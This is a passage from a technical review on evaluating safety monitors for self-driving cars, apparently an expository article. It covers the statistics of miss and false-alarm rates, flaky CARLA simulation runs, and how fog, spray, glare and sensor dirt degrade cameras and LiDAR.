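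The tester has to give the surrounding traffic the same starting positions and random choices in the runs with and without the monitor, or repeat the runs often enough to rule out chance. The simulation should also continue after the car has stopped. An emergency stop could not lead to a rear-end collision on Bansal and colleagues' empty road, but it might in traffic. Running safe scenes with and without the monitor shows how much it interferes with driving when there is no danger. In the test with the obstacle beside the lane, Perception Simplex prevented nine of ten cars from finishing a route that all ten finished without it.

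Some studies report fewer collisions without rerunning the scene. *GuardAD* (2026), which describes a safeguard for vision-language driving models, applied a driving model to recordings of a human driver steering through a CARLA scene in which a pedestrian rushes into the lane. It reports collisions in 65% of 20 trials for the model alone and 40% with the safeguard. However, it counts a collision as avoided if the model or the safeguard called for a stop within the 2.5 seconds before impact. A stop command 0.2 seconds before impact would therefore count as a success, although a car travelling at 50 km/h would by then be less than three metres from the pedestrian and could hardly slow down.

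Even a proper comparison only shows how the monitor performs on a simulated car. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* warns that simulations tend to leave out errors in how a vehicle carries out its commands, and so overestimate safety margins. A crash that the monitor prevents by half a metre in CARLA might still happen on a real car with worn brakes.

### Rates and thresholds need real driving data

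A miss rate is an average over many kinds of failure, so it depends on how often each kind occurs. Before evolution, EvoEye missed 51% of unsafe frames on the highway and 35% at the intersection. Its overall miss rate would be about 49% if nine in ten unsafe frames came from the highway, but about 37% if nine in ten came from the intersection. CARLA can't show how often each kind of failure occurs on real roads. Cheng and colleagues chose their parameter ranges to produce conflicts, and three-quarters of their intersection test runs ended in a crash. Their scenarios also omit real failures that begin with a dirty or dazzled sensor. Repeated runs of similar scenes provide less information than the same number of runs of varied scenes.

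The number of false alarms per kilometre depends on ordinary driving, which these experiments hardly contain. On the highway, EvoEye raised alarms on about 7% of safe frames. At 20 frames a second and 100 km/h, that would be about 50 frames with false alarms per kilometre, which could form one long alarm or dozens of short ones. The real rate might be much lower, because a driver does not meet six vehicles that overtake, cut in and brake on every kilometre. It might also be higher, because spray, glare and unusual objects can set off alarms that never occur in CARLA.

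A change in the input can shift every risk score, so a threshold may give a different false-alarm rate on new data. This happened on a small scale in EvoEye's highway results, where the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gave 7% on other runs of the same scenario in the same simulator.

In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to hold the miss rate in CARLA at 10%. They gave two vision-language models the camera image with the planned path drawn on it and asked whether the path was safe. Without calibration, the models flagged only 4.6% and 39.1% of the paths that led to a collision within 2.5 seconds.

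The researchers then used conformal prediction to set the threshold. In its basic form, this method ranks known unsafe examples by risk score and sets the threshold just low enough for 90% of them to trigger the alarm. A new unsafe example will then have at least a 90% chance of triggering the alarm, if it comes from the same source as the known ones.

New CARLA scenarios broke that condition. With one threshold for all scenes, the monitor caught 77.5% and 80.5% of unsafe frames instead of 90%. A refined version, which gives more weight to similar past scenes, reached 89.6% and 88.4%, but it also raised alarms on 51.8% and 44.5% of safe frames. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that the frames within a drive resemble one another and that the test scenarios differ from those used for calibration, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. The simulated camera was the same throughout. A real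 camera would change the input further, so engineers can reuse the method but have to recalculate the threshold from real recordings.

CARLA studies seldom collect such data. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* covers about 100 papers on driving systems that learn by trial and reward, and finds that the overwhelming majority of this work remains in simulation. Several groups left vehicle tests to future work. Even projects that had built a virtual copy of a campus or a golf-cart prototype had not yet collected real sensor data. One decision module that estimates its own uncertainty doubled the computing delay, and its developers had run it only in simulators. The review selected papers that use CARLA and focuses on driving systems, so it does not measure how often researchers test monitors physically. But EvoEye, Synergistic Simplex and Marques and colleagues'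 monitor were also evaluated only in simulation.

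## Why do clean, repeatable runs overstate reliability?

A monitor can catch every failure in hundreds of CARLA runs and still miss many on the road. The runs resemble one another, contain far more failures than ordinary driving, and leave out the conditions where failures are most common. The alarm threshold also comes from clean data, so it may be wrong when the sensor data is noisy.

### Thirty runs of one scene

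As an illustration, suppose a monitor faces 300 simulated failures and raises an alarm in time for all of them. Its true miss rate need not be zero. Even a monitor that misses one failure in 200 has a 22% chance of such a perfect record. If the failures are independent and the true miss rate is p, the chance of no miss in n failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

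p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, p is about 1%. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three for the same problem, which puts the upper limit at 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials with more than 30 patients in which nobody had a particular side effect.

Now suppose the 300 failures come from only ten scenes, each run 30 times with the same outcome every time. The tester has only ten independent results, and the formula with n = 10 gives an upper limit of about 26%. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same problem in health surveys, where measuring more than one patient per practice would add nothing if all the patients in a practice were identical.

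Repeats are usually similar rather than identical. Statisticians then calculate the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would carry as much information:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of runs and m is the number of runs per scene. The correlation r is 0 if two runs of one scene are no more alike than runs of different scenes, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses the denominator to calculate how many students a trial needs when the students are in seminar groups. The table applies the formula to ten scenes with 30 runs each.

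| Correlation r | Effective sample size | Upper limit of the miss rate after no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes three-quarters of the information. Most correlations in education lie between 0 and 0.2. Runs of one simulated scene share the same road, traffic and weather, so they are probably much more alike than students in one seminar.

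The limits in the middle rows are approximate. The tester can't estimate r from a test without misses, because every outcome is the same. The tester can instead estimate r from the monitor's risk scores, which vary even when no miss occurs, or take the more cautious approach of counting each scene once. Under that approach, ten identical runs of one scene count as a single test. The Synergistic Simplex experiments repeated each scene ten times.

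Video frames inflate the count in the same way. EvoEye's roughly 1,500 unsafe highway frames, at 20 frames a second, come from only 25 crashes. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* estimates uncertainty by drawing random samples of whole scenes instead of single frames, so that neighbouring frames do not count as independent evidence.

Running new scenes need not take more computing time than repeating old ones. In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), the CARLA scenarios averaged about 13 minutes each. At that rate, 300 runs take about 65 hours, whether they cover ten scenes or 300. Writing more scenes takes extra work, but a program can do much of it by choosing speeds and starting positions at random.

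### Rare failures make most alarms false

Testers deliberately make dangerous events that are rare on the road frequent in simulation. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) lists this as an advantage of simulation, but it also makes a monitor's alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary driving.

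The table uses invented rates for a monitor that catches 95% of failures and raises an alarm in 1% of safe windows. It applies them to a million time windows, first in a test set with many failures and then on a road where failures are rare.

| | Test set: one window in 10 contains a failure | Road: one window in 10,000 contains a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 95,000 | 95 |
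| False alarms | 9,000 | 9,999 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 91% | 1% |

The monitor has the same miss rate and false-alarm rate in both columns, but almost all of its alarms in the test set signal real danger, compared with almost none on the road. With three-second windows, the road column corresponds to one false alarm every five minutes and one failure about every eight hours. If the driving system failed only once in a million windows, roughly one alarm in 10,000 would be correct.

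The share of failures in a test set also depends on how researchers define a failure. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* examined LaneSegNet, a network that maps the lanes around the car. When the researchers counted an average lane error above 0.3 metres as a failure, 80% of the frames were failures. With a limit of 0.75 metres, only 14% were.

The study also examined VAD, a network that plans the car's path from camera images, on recordings of real driving. A frame counted as a failure if the planned path averaged more than two metres from the human driver's, or hit a road user whom the human driver had avoided. Of 5,119 frames, 31% were failures. Setting aside the fifth of frames that one of the strongest monitors rated riskiest lowered the failure rate among the rest to 17%, so about 89% of the frames set aside were failures, and the monitor had flagged about 3% of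 the safe frames. If its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same on a road where one frame in 10,000 was a failure, only about one alarm in 600 would be correct.

How much false alarms matter depends on the fallback. A car can briefly ease off the throttle many times without harm, but an emergency stop every five minutes would make it useless and risk rear-end collisions. For half of the on-road alarms in the example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take 30,000 independent safe windows, or 25 hours of driving, without a false alarm. Consecutive windows are not independent, so the test would have to be longer.

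### Failures cluster in bad conditions

An average miss rate should weight each condition by its share of failures. Suppose sensors are degraded during 5% of driving, failures are 20 times as frequent during that time, and the monitor's miss rate rises from 1% to 40%. For every 950 failures in clean conditions, 1,000 occur in degraded ones. The monitor misses about 10 of the 950 and 400 of the 1,000, so its overall miss rate is 21%.

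In general, the overall miss rate M is

M = ((1 − d)c + dkb) / ((1 − d) + dk)

where d is the degraded share of driving, k the factor by which failures become more frequent, c the miss rate in clean conditions and b the miss rate in bad ones. The next table keeps c at 1% and b at 40%.

| Degraded share of driving | Failures more frequent by a factor of | Share of failures in degraded conditions | Overall miss rate |
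|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 5% | 5 | 21% | 9% |
| 5% | 20 | 51% | 21% |
| 1% | 20 | 17% | 8% |
| 20% | 20 | 83% | 34% |

A tester who weights the miss rates by driving time and forgets that failures cluster would also get the result in the first row. In the main example, they would get 3% instead of 21%.

The formula also shows that improving the monitor in bad conditions would help more than perfecting it in clean ones. Reducing c from 1% to zero would lower the overall miss rate only from 21.0% to 20.5%, while halving b would lower it to 11%. A developer who tests only in clear weather will work on reducing c without ever measuring b. Keeping the car off the road in bad conditions would also help by reducing d, but the car must recognise those conditions in time.

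Clean tests set d to zero. For example, *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* describes a contest for programs that generate driving tests. To keep the task simple, the organisers used only sunny weather and flat, two-lane roads surrounded by grass. That was reasonable for comparing the programs, but a miss rate measured on such roads would be c alone.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* found a similar pattern on curved roads. It reports each monitor's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe frame (0.5 is guessing). When failure meant that VAD's planned position after three seconds was more than a metre to the side of the human driver's, the best monitor scored 0.909 overall. The failure rate rose from 24.7% on nearly straight paths to 52.5% on strongly curved ones, where the best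 AUROC was only about 0.70. Monitoring was therefore weakest where failures were most common. These figures are for curves, not fog, so they can't replace k and b for degraded sensors, but they show that k and b can rise together in real driving data.

### Noise shifts the scores and leaves the threshold behind

Sensor noise can raise or lower a monitor's risk score. SelfOracle's autoencoder can't reconstruct random camera grain, so grain tends to raise its score. A monitor that takes object lists as input may give a lower score if noise removes a pedestrian from the list, because the scene then appears emptier.

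This example assumes that the scores of safe windows and failures are each normally distributed, with means of 0.20 and 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05. On clean data, a threshold of 0.316 gives a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%. In the table, the threshold stays the same and the scores change.

| Effect of noise on the scores | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
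| None | 1% | 5% | 0.998 |
| All scores rise by 0.05 | 9% | 0.4% | 0.998 |
| All scores fall by 0.05 | 0.04% | 25% | 0.998 |
| The standard deviation doubles | 12% | 20% | 0.921 |

AUROC stays the same in the second and third rows because a uniform shift doesn't change which scores are higher. A fivefold rise in the miss rate might therefore not show up in a study that reports only AUROC. Moving the threshold by 0.05 would fully correct for either shift, but not for the change in the last row, where the scores of safe windows and failures overlap more. Restoring the 1% false-alarm rate there would raise the miss rate to 63%.

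A fall in the scores is more dangerous than a rise and harder to notice. When scores fall, false alarms almost disappear, which may look like an improvement, and misses become visible only when failures occur. A rise soon becomes obvious because the monitor keeps interrupting the drive. SelfOracle's scores rose when the weather or light changed.

### A high score can come from recognising turns

Pooling easy and difficult situations into one score can make a monitor look better than it is, even on a well-chosen test set. For example, a test set might contain 800 frames of straight driving with 16 failures and 200 frames of turning with 80 failures. A trivial monitor that raises an alarm in every turn catches 80 of the 96 failures, or 83%, and raises false alarms in only 13% of safe frames. Its AUROC is 0.85. But it gives every turning frame the same score, so it cannot distinguish the 80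 dangerous turning frames from the 120 safe ones.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* found this effect in monitors of VAD. It counted a plan as a failure if the planned direction in the last of three seconds differed from the human driver's by more than ten degrees. A monitor trained on VAD's internal activity reached an AUROC of 0.910, and one that used only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path reached 0.922. Combining both raised this to 0.925, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. All the monitors scored high largely because they separated turns from straight driving, and they performed close to chance on strongly curved paths, where most of the failures occurred.

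Knowing that turns are riskier is somewhat useful because the car could take them more slowly, but a monitor that relied only on this would raise an alarm at every corner. A test that mixes clear and foggy runs can mislead in the same way. If most failures happen in fog, a monitor that only detects fog will score well even if it can't distinguish dangerous foggy moments from safe ones. Testers can check for this by scoring foggy and clear runs separately.

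The study also tested whether detectors of unfamiliar input could identify VAD's failures, defined as a collision or a large deviation from the human path. One detector compared the front camera's features with those from training and had an AUROC of 0.500, the same as guessing. Another did this with VAD's internal bird's-eye view of the scene and had an AUROC of 0.526. A bird's-eye-view detector reached 0.729 on LaneSegNet, so unfamiliarity helped identify errors in the lane map but hardly helped identify errors in the planned path.

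### CARLA's runs also vary by accident

Runs with identical settings can end differently in CARLA. Chance and colleagues measured this variation in version 0.9.6 at a simulated T-junction. They gave cars and pedestrians fixed routes, used no driving system, and ran each of six scenes 1,000 times. They recorded all positions every tenth of a second and calculated how far these spread around their average. They considered a spread of up to one centimetre acceptable.

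| Scene | Largest spread, all runs | Largest spread before any collision, computer load up to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | below a billionth of a millimetre | below a billionth of a millimetre |
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars, collision | 31 cm | 1 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, collision | 59 cm | 1.5 billionths of a millimetre |

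The two main causes of variation between runs were collisions and heavy computer load. After a car hit the pedestrian, the car's path varied widely between runs. Five seconds later, the path of a second car that had not been involved also varied widely. High load probably changed the order or timing of the calculations. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation but did not remove it. These results apply to one computer and an old version of CARLA.

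Variation can also be too rare to notice. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three deviated by more than ten centimetres. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 100 runs would have a 74% chance of seeing no deviation.

A driving system can amplify small differences between runs of the same test until it passes in one run and fails in the next. Engineers call such tests flaky. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran random CARLA tests ten times each with three driving systems. They checked whether the car stayed in its lane, kept its distance from other vehicles and from fixed objects, and reached its destination.

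| Driving system | Tests | Tests with both passes and failures, by requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic Manager, CARLA's autopilot | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| Pylot, built from separate modules | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| Transfuser, a single neural network | 100 | 0–40% |

In one Pylot test, the car avoided a bicycle in one run and hit it in another. Running a test only once can therefore make a system look safer than it is. When Amini and colleagues ran each Pylot test once, the car came too close to other vehicles in 19 tests. When they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result, the number rose to 66.

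Later work confirms that the problem is common. In *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) judged 31.3% of benchmark scenarios potentially flaky in CARLA and none in MetaDrive, another open-source simulator. In a further study of the two simulators, they put the share of flaky scenarios at 43.6%. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) note in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* that outcomes can also differ between simulators.

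Discarding flaky tests makes the remaining results more repeatable, but it may also remove close calls, in which a few centimetres separate a pass from a crash. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky and removed them from its dataset. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found physically impossible events in only one, where the street disappeared beneath the car. They recommend investigating the others, which may contain real failures of the driving system.

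### Why accidental variation cannot replace real variation

CARLA's unpredictability is a poor substitute for the disorder of real roads because its sources are different. A busy processor may delay a calculation, and a collision may throw a car in a slightly different direction, but neither dirties a camera lens. The Traffic Manager drives on ground truth and uses no camera, yet up to 16% of its tests had outcomes that changed between runs, so sensor quality cannot explain any of that variation.

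Accidental variation also covers only conditions close to the original scene. Chance and colleagues distinguish precision, the agreement between repeated runs, from accuracy, the agreement between their average and reality. More repeats improve only precision. Suppose a monitor misses 20 of 1,000 independent failures in simulated daylight. The estimated miss rate is 2%, give or take 0.9 percentage points. With 10,000 failures and the same miss rate, the margin shrinks to 0.3 points, but the estimate still applies only to daylight and would not reveal a 40% miss rate in fog.

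Timing varies randomly between runs, so its effect tends to average out over many runs. Dirt, however, can stay on a lens for the whole drive, and fog can impair the camera and the LiDAR together. Repeating a test set without dirt or fog cannot reveal the errors they cause.

Flakiness, where runs of the same scene end differently, can make the evidence look stronger than it is because it lowers the correlation r and raises the effective sample size. But when a busy computer causes the differences, the extra information is more about the computer than the traffic. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore treat a simulator's non-determinism as an obstacle to measuring the reality gap, not as part of the gap.

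### Repetition is still needed to find causes

Controlled repetition is still useful for diagnosing failures. An engineer who wants to know why a monitor missed a pedestrian has to reproduce the miss, change one thing and see whether the monitor still fails. On a real road, the light, the traffic and the pedestrian would all have changed by the second attempt. Chance and colleagues make the same point about software errors, which are hard to find and fix unless a failed test gives the same result when repeated.

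*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) addresses how randomness complicates delta debugging, which removes parts of a failing test, such as a parked car or a cyclist, and reruns it until only the parts needed for the failure remain. Suppose a scene fails in three runs out of ten, and the engineer removes the cyclist. If the next run passes, the cyclist may have been the cause, but there was a 70% chance of a pass anyway. The engineer would need nine passes in a row to bring the probability of such a coincidence below 5%, whereas one pass would be enough in a fully repeatable simulation.

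Accidental variation is therefore worth reducing. Chance and colleagues recommend a fixed time step, fixed starting values for random numbers and a computer load below 75%. They also advise ending a run at the first collision, since later positions are unreliable. A rear-end collision after an emergency stop still counts as a result, but the movements after the impact do not. Even with these controls, two runs with the same settings may have different traffic. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, CARLA does not record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it managed to place in the scene, so the tester has to count them in each run to notice a difference.

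## How do real sensors degrade, and what does that do to a monitor?

Fog, spray, darkness and dirt remove information from a sensor's data, and some of them also add false information. A monitor may therefore miss a pedestrian who disappears from the data and raise no alarm, or it may raise alarms constantly because many nonexistent obstacles appear. The degradation differs between cameras, LiDAR and radar, and can change within a second.

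### Fog

Fog droplets scatter light out of its path. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use the standard definition of visibility: the distance V at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its value in clear air. Contrast falls exponentially with distance, so

e^(−bV) = 0.05, which gives b = ln(20)/V ≈ 3/V.

Here b is the extinction coefficient, the rate per metre at which fog weakens light. From a surface at distance d, a camera receives

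I = J·e^(−bd) + A·(1 − e^(−bd)),

where J is the surface's brightness in clear air and A is the brightness of the fog itself. The fog adds nearly the same grey to a pedestrian and to the wall just behind him, so the contrast between them shrinks by the factor e^(−bd). A LiDAR pulse has to cross the fog twice, and its signal shrinks by e^(−2bd).

At a visibility of 50 metres, b is 0.06 per metre. An object 50 metres away keeps e^(−3), or 5%, of its contrast in the camera image. The LiDAR signal from the same object has e^(−6), or about 0.25%, of the strength it would have in clear air.

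| Distance (visibility 50 m) | Camera contrast left | LiDAR signal left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% |
| 25 m | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% |
| 100 m | 0.25% | 0.0006% |

CARLA's LiDAR formula calculates loss over the one-way distance, so a tester who wants the round-trip loss has to set the attenuation to 2b, which is 0.12 per metre in this fog.

A more powerful laser helps surprisingly little. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021), a method for adding weather to LiDAR data, estimates the maximum range as ln(S)/(2b), where S is the ratio of signal to noise. With a ratio of 100, the range in this fog is 38 metres. Making the laser ten times as strong adds only 19 metres. (The estimate leaves out the normal weakening of an echo with distance, so the real gain would be smaller.)

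Fog also reflects some of the laser light straight back. If this backscatter is stronger than the echo from a car, the LiDAR may report a point in the fog and lose the one on the car. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this could happen. They placed one to three vehicles 10 to 20 metres from a LiDAR in a car park, blew machine-made fog in front of them and recorded the complete returning signal. Most commercial LiDARs output only the two or three strongest echoes per ray. In the hardest condition, where the vehicles' echoes averaged less than 40% of their clear-air strength, the vehicle's echo was among the three strongest for only 34.9% of the rays aimed at it, compared with 65.8% in the middle condition.

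*Simulating Realistic Rain, Snow, and Fog Variations*, by Teufel, Volk and colleagues, describes a fog model fitted in two ways to recordings from a fog chamber. At 50 metres' visibility, their formulas remove or displace between 66% and 78% of the points on a surface 10 metres away. Roughly a fifth of the affected points reappear as false points, on average two metres beyond the sensor's minimum range. Bansal and colleagues' safety layer groups LiDAR points into obstacles and brakes for them, so it might brake for a cluster of these false points and miss a real obstacle further away that returned too few points to form a group.

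Older measurements in the same chamber show how fog shortens a LiDAR's range. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, had a person move a highly reflective panel away from four LiDARs. When visibility was below 40 metres, the sensors lost the panel well before 25 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 30 metres to stop if it starts braking after one second and decelerates at 6 metres per second squared. Newer sensors may do better, but the exponential loss applies to them too.

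The effect of fog on LiDAR depends on more than visibility. Bijelic and colleagues found that at about 13 metres' visibility, fog with small droplets disturbed the LiDARs more than fog with large ones. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) also criticises models that assume a fixed relationship between visibility and backscatter. Real fog is also patchy, so part of a car can disappear while the rest returns a normal signal.

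Radar is largely immune to fog. Panwar and colleagues point out that fog droplets, which measure 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, are too small to have much effect on a car radar's waves, which are about 4 millimetres long.

### Rain, spray and snow

Teufel and colleagues estimate that a litre of air holds about one drop in rain and about 100,000 droplets in fog, so most laser pulses in rain reach their target. Water on the road can do more harm than falling rain, because tyres throw it up as spray. According to *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023), the amount of spray depends mainly on the vehicle's speed and the depth of the water. A car can therefore meet dense spray after the rain has stopped.

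*A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) examined how spray from an overtaking vehicle on a wet road affects cameras and LiDAR. Droplets in the air and water on the windscreen reduced the contrast of the camera image, and at night the camera detector sometimes missed vehicles completely. The LiDAR detector reported nonexistent objects inside the spray and, with one of the LiDARs blocked, also missed the vehicle producing it. In *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024), a thin curtain of sprayed mist removed 57% to 63% of the LiDAR points on a car's front end.

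Falling snow hides objects and adds false points. Snow on the ground and on vehicles also changes how those surfaces reflect light. Teufel and colleagues found that snow-covered roads returned about 25% more laser light than clear ones, whereas their model reduces the signal from wet surfaces by 10%.

### Glare and darkness

When low sun shines into a camera, pixels in the brightest part of the image reach their maximum value. A pedestrian there has the same pixel value as the sky behind him, so no later processing can separate them. In darkness the camera collects too little light, and random noise covers weak contrasts. Headlights and wet roads can produce both problems in one image.

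A LiDAR supplies its own light, so it works well at night, but sunlight raises its background noise. In *Simulation of LIDAR sensors in real environmental conditions*, Vargas Rivero (2024) kept a LiDAR outdoors for nine months and found that a tester can simulate changing sunlight by changing the sensor's noise level. In the range estimate above, ten times as much noise shortens the range by the same 19 metres that a laser ten times as strong would add.

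Recorded data on glare are scarce, and much less common than night recordings. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reviews public radar datasets that cover bad conditions, and says that one of them, aiMotive, has a small number of glare scenes.

### Dirt and faults in the sensor itself

*Occluded nuScenes* (2025) describes how water drops on a lens smear and blur the image behind them but leave the overall structure of the scene recognisable. Mud can block part of the view completely. The effect of dirt on a LiDAR differs from one car model to another, because how it sticks depends on the shape and material of the sensor's cover. Vargas Rivero therefore proposes collecting dirt from real covers and measuring how it changes the light, instead of using one general model.

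A network can learn to mark the dirty parts of an image, but published scores for this task may be unreliable. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found imprecise labels in the widely used WoodScape dataset. They also found data leakage, meaning that information from the test images had reached the training set, so a network can score well by remembering images.

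Other faults leave every image sharp and still make the data wrong:

- **Misalignment.** If a parking bump turns a camera by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears 0.9 metres to the side. That can move a parked car into the lane, or a pedestrian out of it.
- **Timing faults.** If the camera lags the LiDAR by 50 milliseconds, a cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second appears in two places 25 centimetres apart. For a car crossing at 15 metres per second, the gap is 75 centimetres.
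- **Interference.** Another car's radar or laser can raise the noise or create an echo from an object that does not exist.
- **Ageing.** A lens slowly turns hazy, a laser weakens, and pixels fail. A threshold that suited the new sensor may no longer suit the old one.

There is much less evidence on these faults than on weather. The datasets in Peng and colleagues' review, for example, are classified by weather and light, with no category for faults such as a bent bracket or a slow clock.

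### When sensor quality changes quickly

A constant level of noise is easier to handle than volatility (rapid or irregular changes in sensor quality), because engineers can measure the noise and adjust the alarm threshold. Many monitors smooth their risk score over time, as SelfOracle does with a running average, and the length of the averaging window determines which changes they can detect.

Suppose a sensor delivers 20 frames a second, and a monitor's score is 0.20 when the sensor is clean and 0.40 when it is blinded. The alarm threshold is 0.316. The table compares three designs. One averages the score over the last three seconds, one uses each frame by itself, and one raises an alarm when the score jumps by at least 0.1 between frames.

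| Event | Three-second average | Single frames | Jump between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare for one second at a tunnel exit | No alarm, the average peaks at 0.27 | Immediate alarm | Immediate alarm |
| Spray for 0.3 seconds, every two seconds | No alarm, the average peaks at 0.24 | 1,800 alarms an hour | 1,800 alarms an hour |
| Dirt that builds up evenly over an hour | Alarm after 35 minutes | Alarm after 35 minutes | No alarm |

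At 20 metres per second, the car drives 20 metres during the second of glare at the tunnel exit. If the glare continued, the averaging monitor would raise its alarm after 1.7 seconds, or 35 metres. Averaging over a shorter period would raise the alarm sooner but would also let through more of the spray alarms. The dirt changes the score by only about three millionths per frame, far below any useful threshold for detecting a sudden jump. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline from recent driving could also miss the dirt, because each minute looks almost like the one before.

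Sudden changes also leave little time for the fallback. Vargas Rivero argues that a self-driving car must cope with bad weather for at least as long as the driver needs to take over. If the driver needs eight seconds, a car at 90 km/h travels 200 metres after the alarm with degraded sensors.

### Measured losses on real recordings

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent figures for cameras. It trained five object detectors only on clear daytime images and tested them on real recordings in bad conditions. The table gives the relative loss of average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false detections. Each range covers the five detectors.

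| Condition | All four classes | Pedestrians | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% | 9–13% | 0% |
| Rain | 19–35% | 21–27% | 51–68% |
| Snow | 16–24% | 1–11% | 45–66% |
| Night | 50–63% | 35–49% | 77–88% |

The clear images came from a different dataset, so part of each loss may be due to differences in cameras, streets or labels. The fog images contained only 23 buses. Nobody had measured how thick this fog was, so the results also don't show that fog is harmless. In simulated fog of known density, Panwar and colleagues found that the score of a detector trained on clear images fell by 19% at 165 metres' visibility, 34% at 100 metres and 61% at 50 metres.

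Peng and colleagues collected LiDAR and radar results on K-Radar, a set of real recordings in seven kinds of weather. A LiDAR detector called VoxelNeXt scored 69.9 in normal weather, 52.6 in heavy snow and 37.2 in sleet. The basic radar detector scored lower in normal weather, at 49.9, but fell only to 44.5 in heavy snow and 41.5 in sleet. Compared with normal weather, sleet lowered the LiDAR detector's score by 47% and the radar detector's by 17%.

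Comparisons across weather conditions can mislead because the streets and traffic differ too. VoxelNeXt scored 83.3 in light snow, well above its result in normal weather. *RADE-Net* (2026), which presents a radar detector, notes that radar systems also do better on K-Radar's bad-weather recordings and attributes this to where the labelled objects are.

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five detectors on two sets of LiDAR recordings from winter roads. They sorted the scans by the number of snow points in the air and found that the detectors became more accurate as snowfall increased. Filtering out the snow points raised accuracy on one dataset by an average of 6.72%, so the falling snow itself did harm. But the cars in heavy snowfall also returned more points, which made them easier to detect. Yang and Bos suspect that snow on the cars enlarged them and made their surfaces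 reflect in more directions, although they have not yet tested this. A degradation monitor that only counted snow points would have raised most of its alarms when these detectors were most accurate.

All these studies measure how well a network detects objects. They make it plausible that failures are more common in bad conditions, but they do not give the miss rate of any safety monitor.

### How a monitor fails along with the sensor

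**The monitor shares the degraded sensor with the driving system.** If a drop of water hides a pedestrian from the camera, a monitor that uses the same camera cannot detect the pedestrian either. Grewal and colleagues' copies of one steering network have this weakness because they all receive the same image. If fog hides a bend, the copies may all output the same straight-ahead steering and so raise no alarm.

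A safety calculation can be badly wrong when the driving system and its monitor share a sensor. Suppose each misses 1% of pedestrians with a clean lens and 60% with a dirty one, and the lens is dirty for 5% of encounters. Each then misses 3.95% on average. An engineer who treated the misses as independent would multiply the two averages and expect both to miss a pedestrian in 0.16% of encounters. But both miss far more often when the lens is dirty, so the true figure is 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.6², or 1.8%, which is nearly 12 times as high.

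**The monitor treats an empty image as an empty road.** If the detector finds no objects, a time-to-collision rule reports no danger and EvoEye may give a low risk score. Monitors that work on raw images can make the same mistake. Dense fog produces a smooth grey image, which an autoencoder may reconstruct more easily than a busy street, so its error could fall.

Confidence scores do not solve this problem, because a detector gives no score to an object it misses. YOLO11m, one of the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested, found 55% of pedestrians in clear daylight and 36% at night. When it did report a pedestrian, it was right about three-quarters of the time in both conditions. For the objects it reported, the average gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy was small, at 2.1 percentage points in clear weather and 1.4 at night.

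A monitor can distinguish an empty road from a blind sensor by checking for a signal that should always be present. A LiDAR, for example, normally receives echoes from the road surface. If the echoes from beyond 20 metres disappear, the monitor should treat the space beyond that distance as unknown, even if the LiDAR detects no objects there. Vargas Rivero similarly used echoes from the asphalt and the air to classify the weather.

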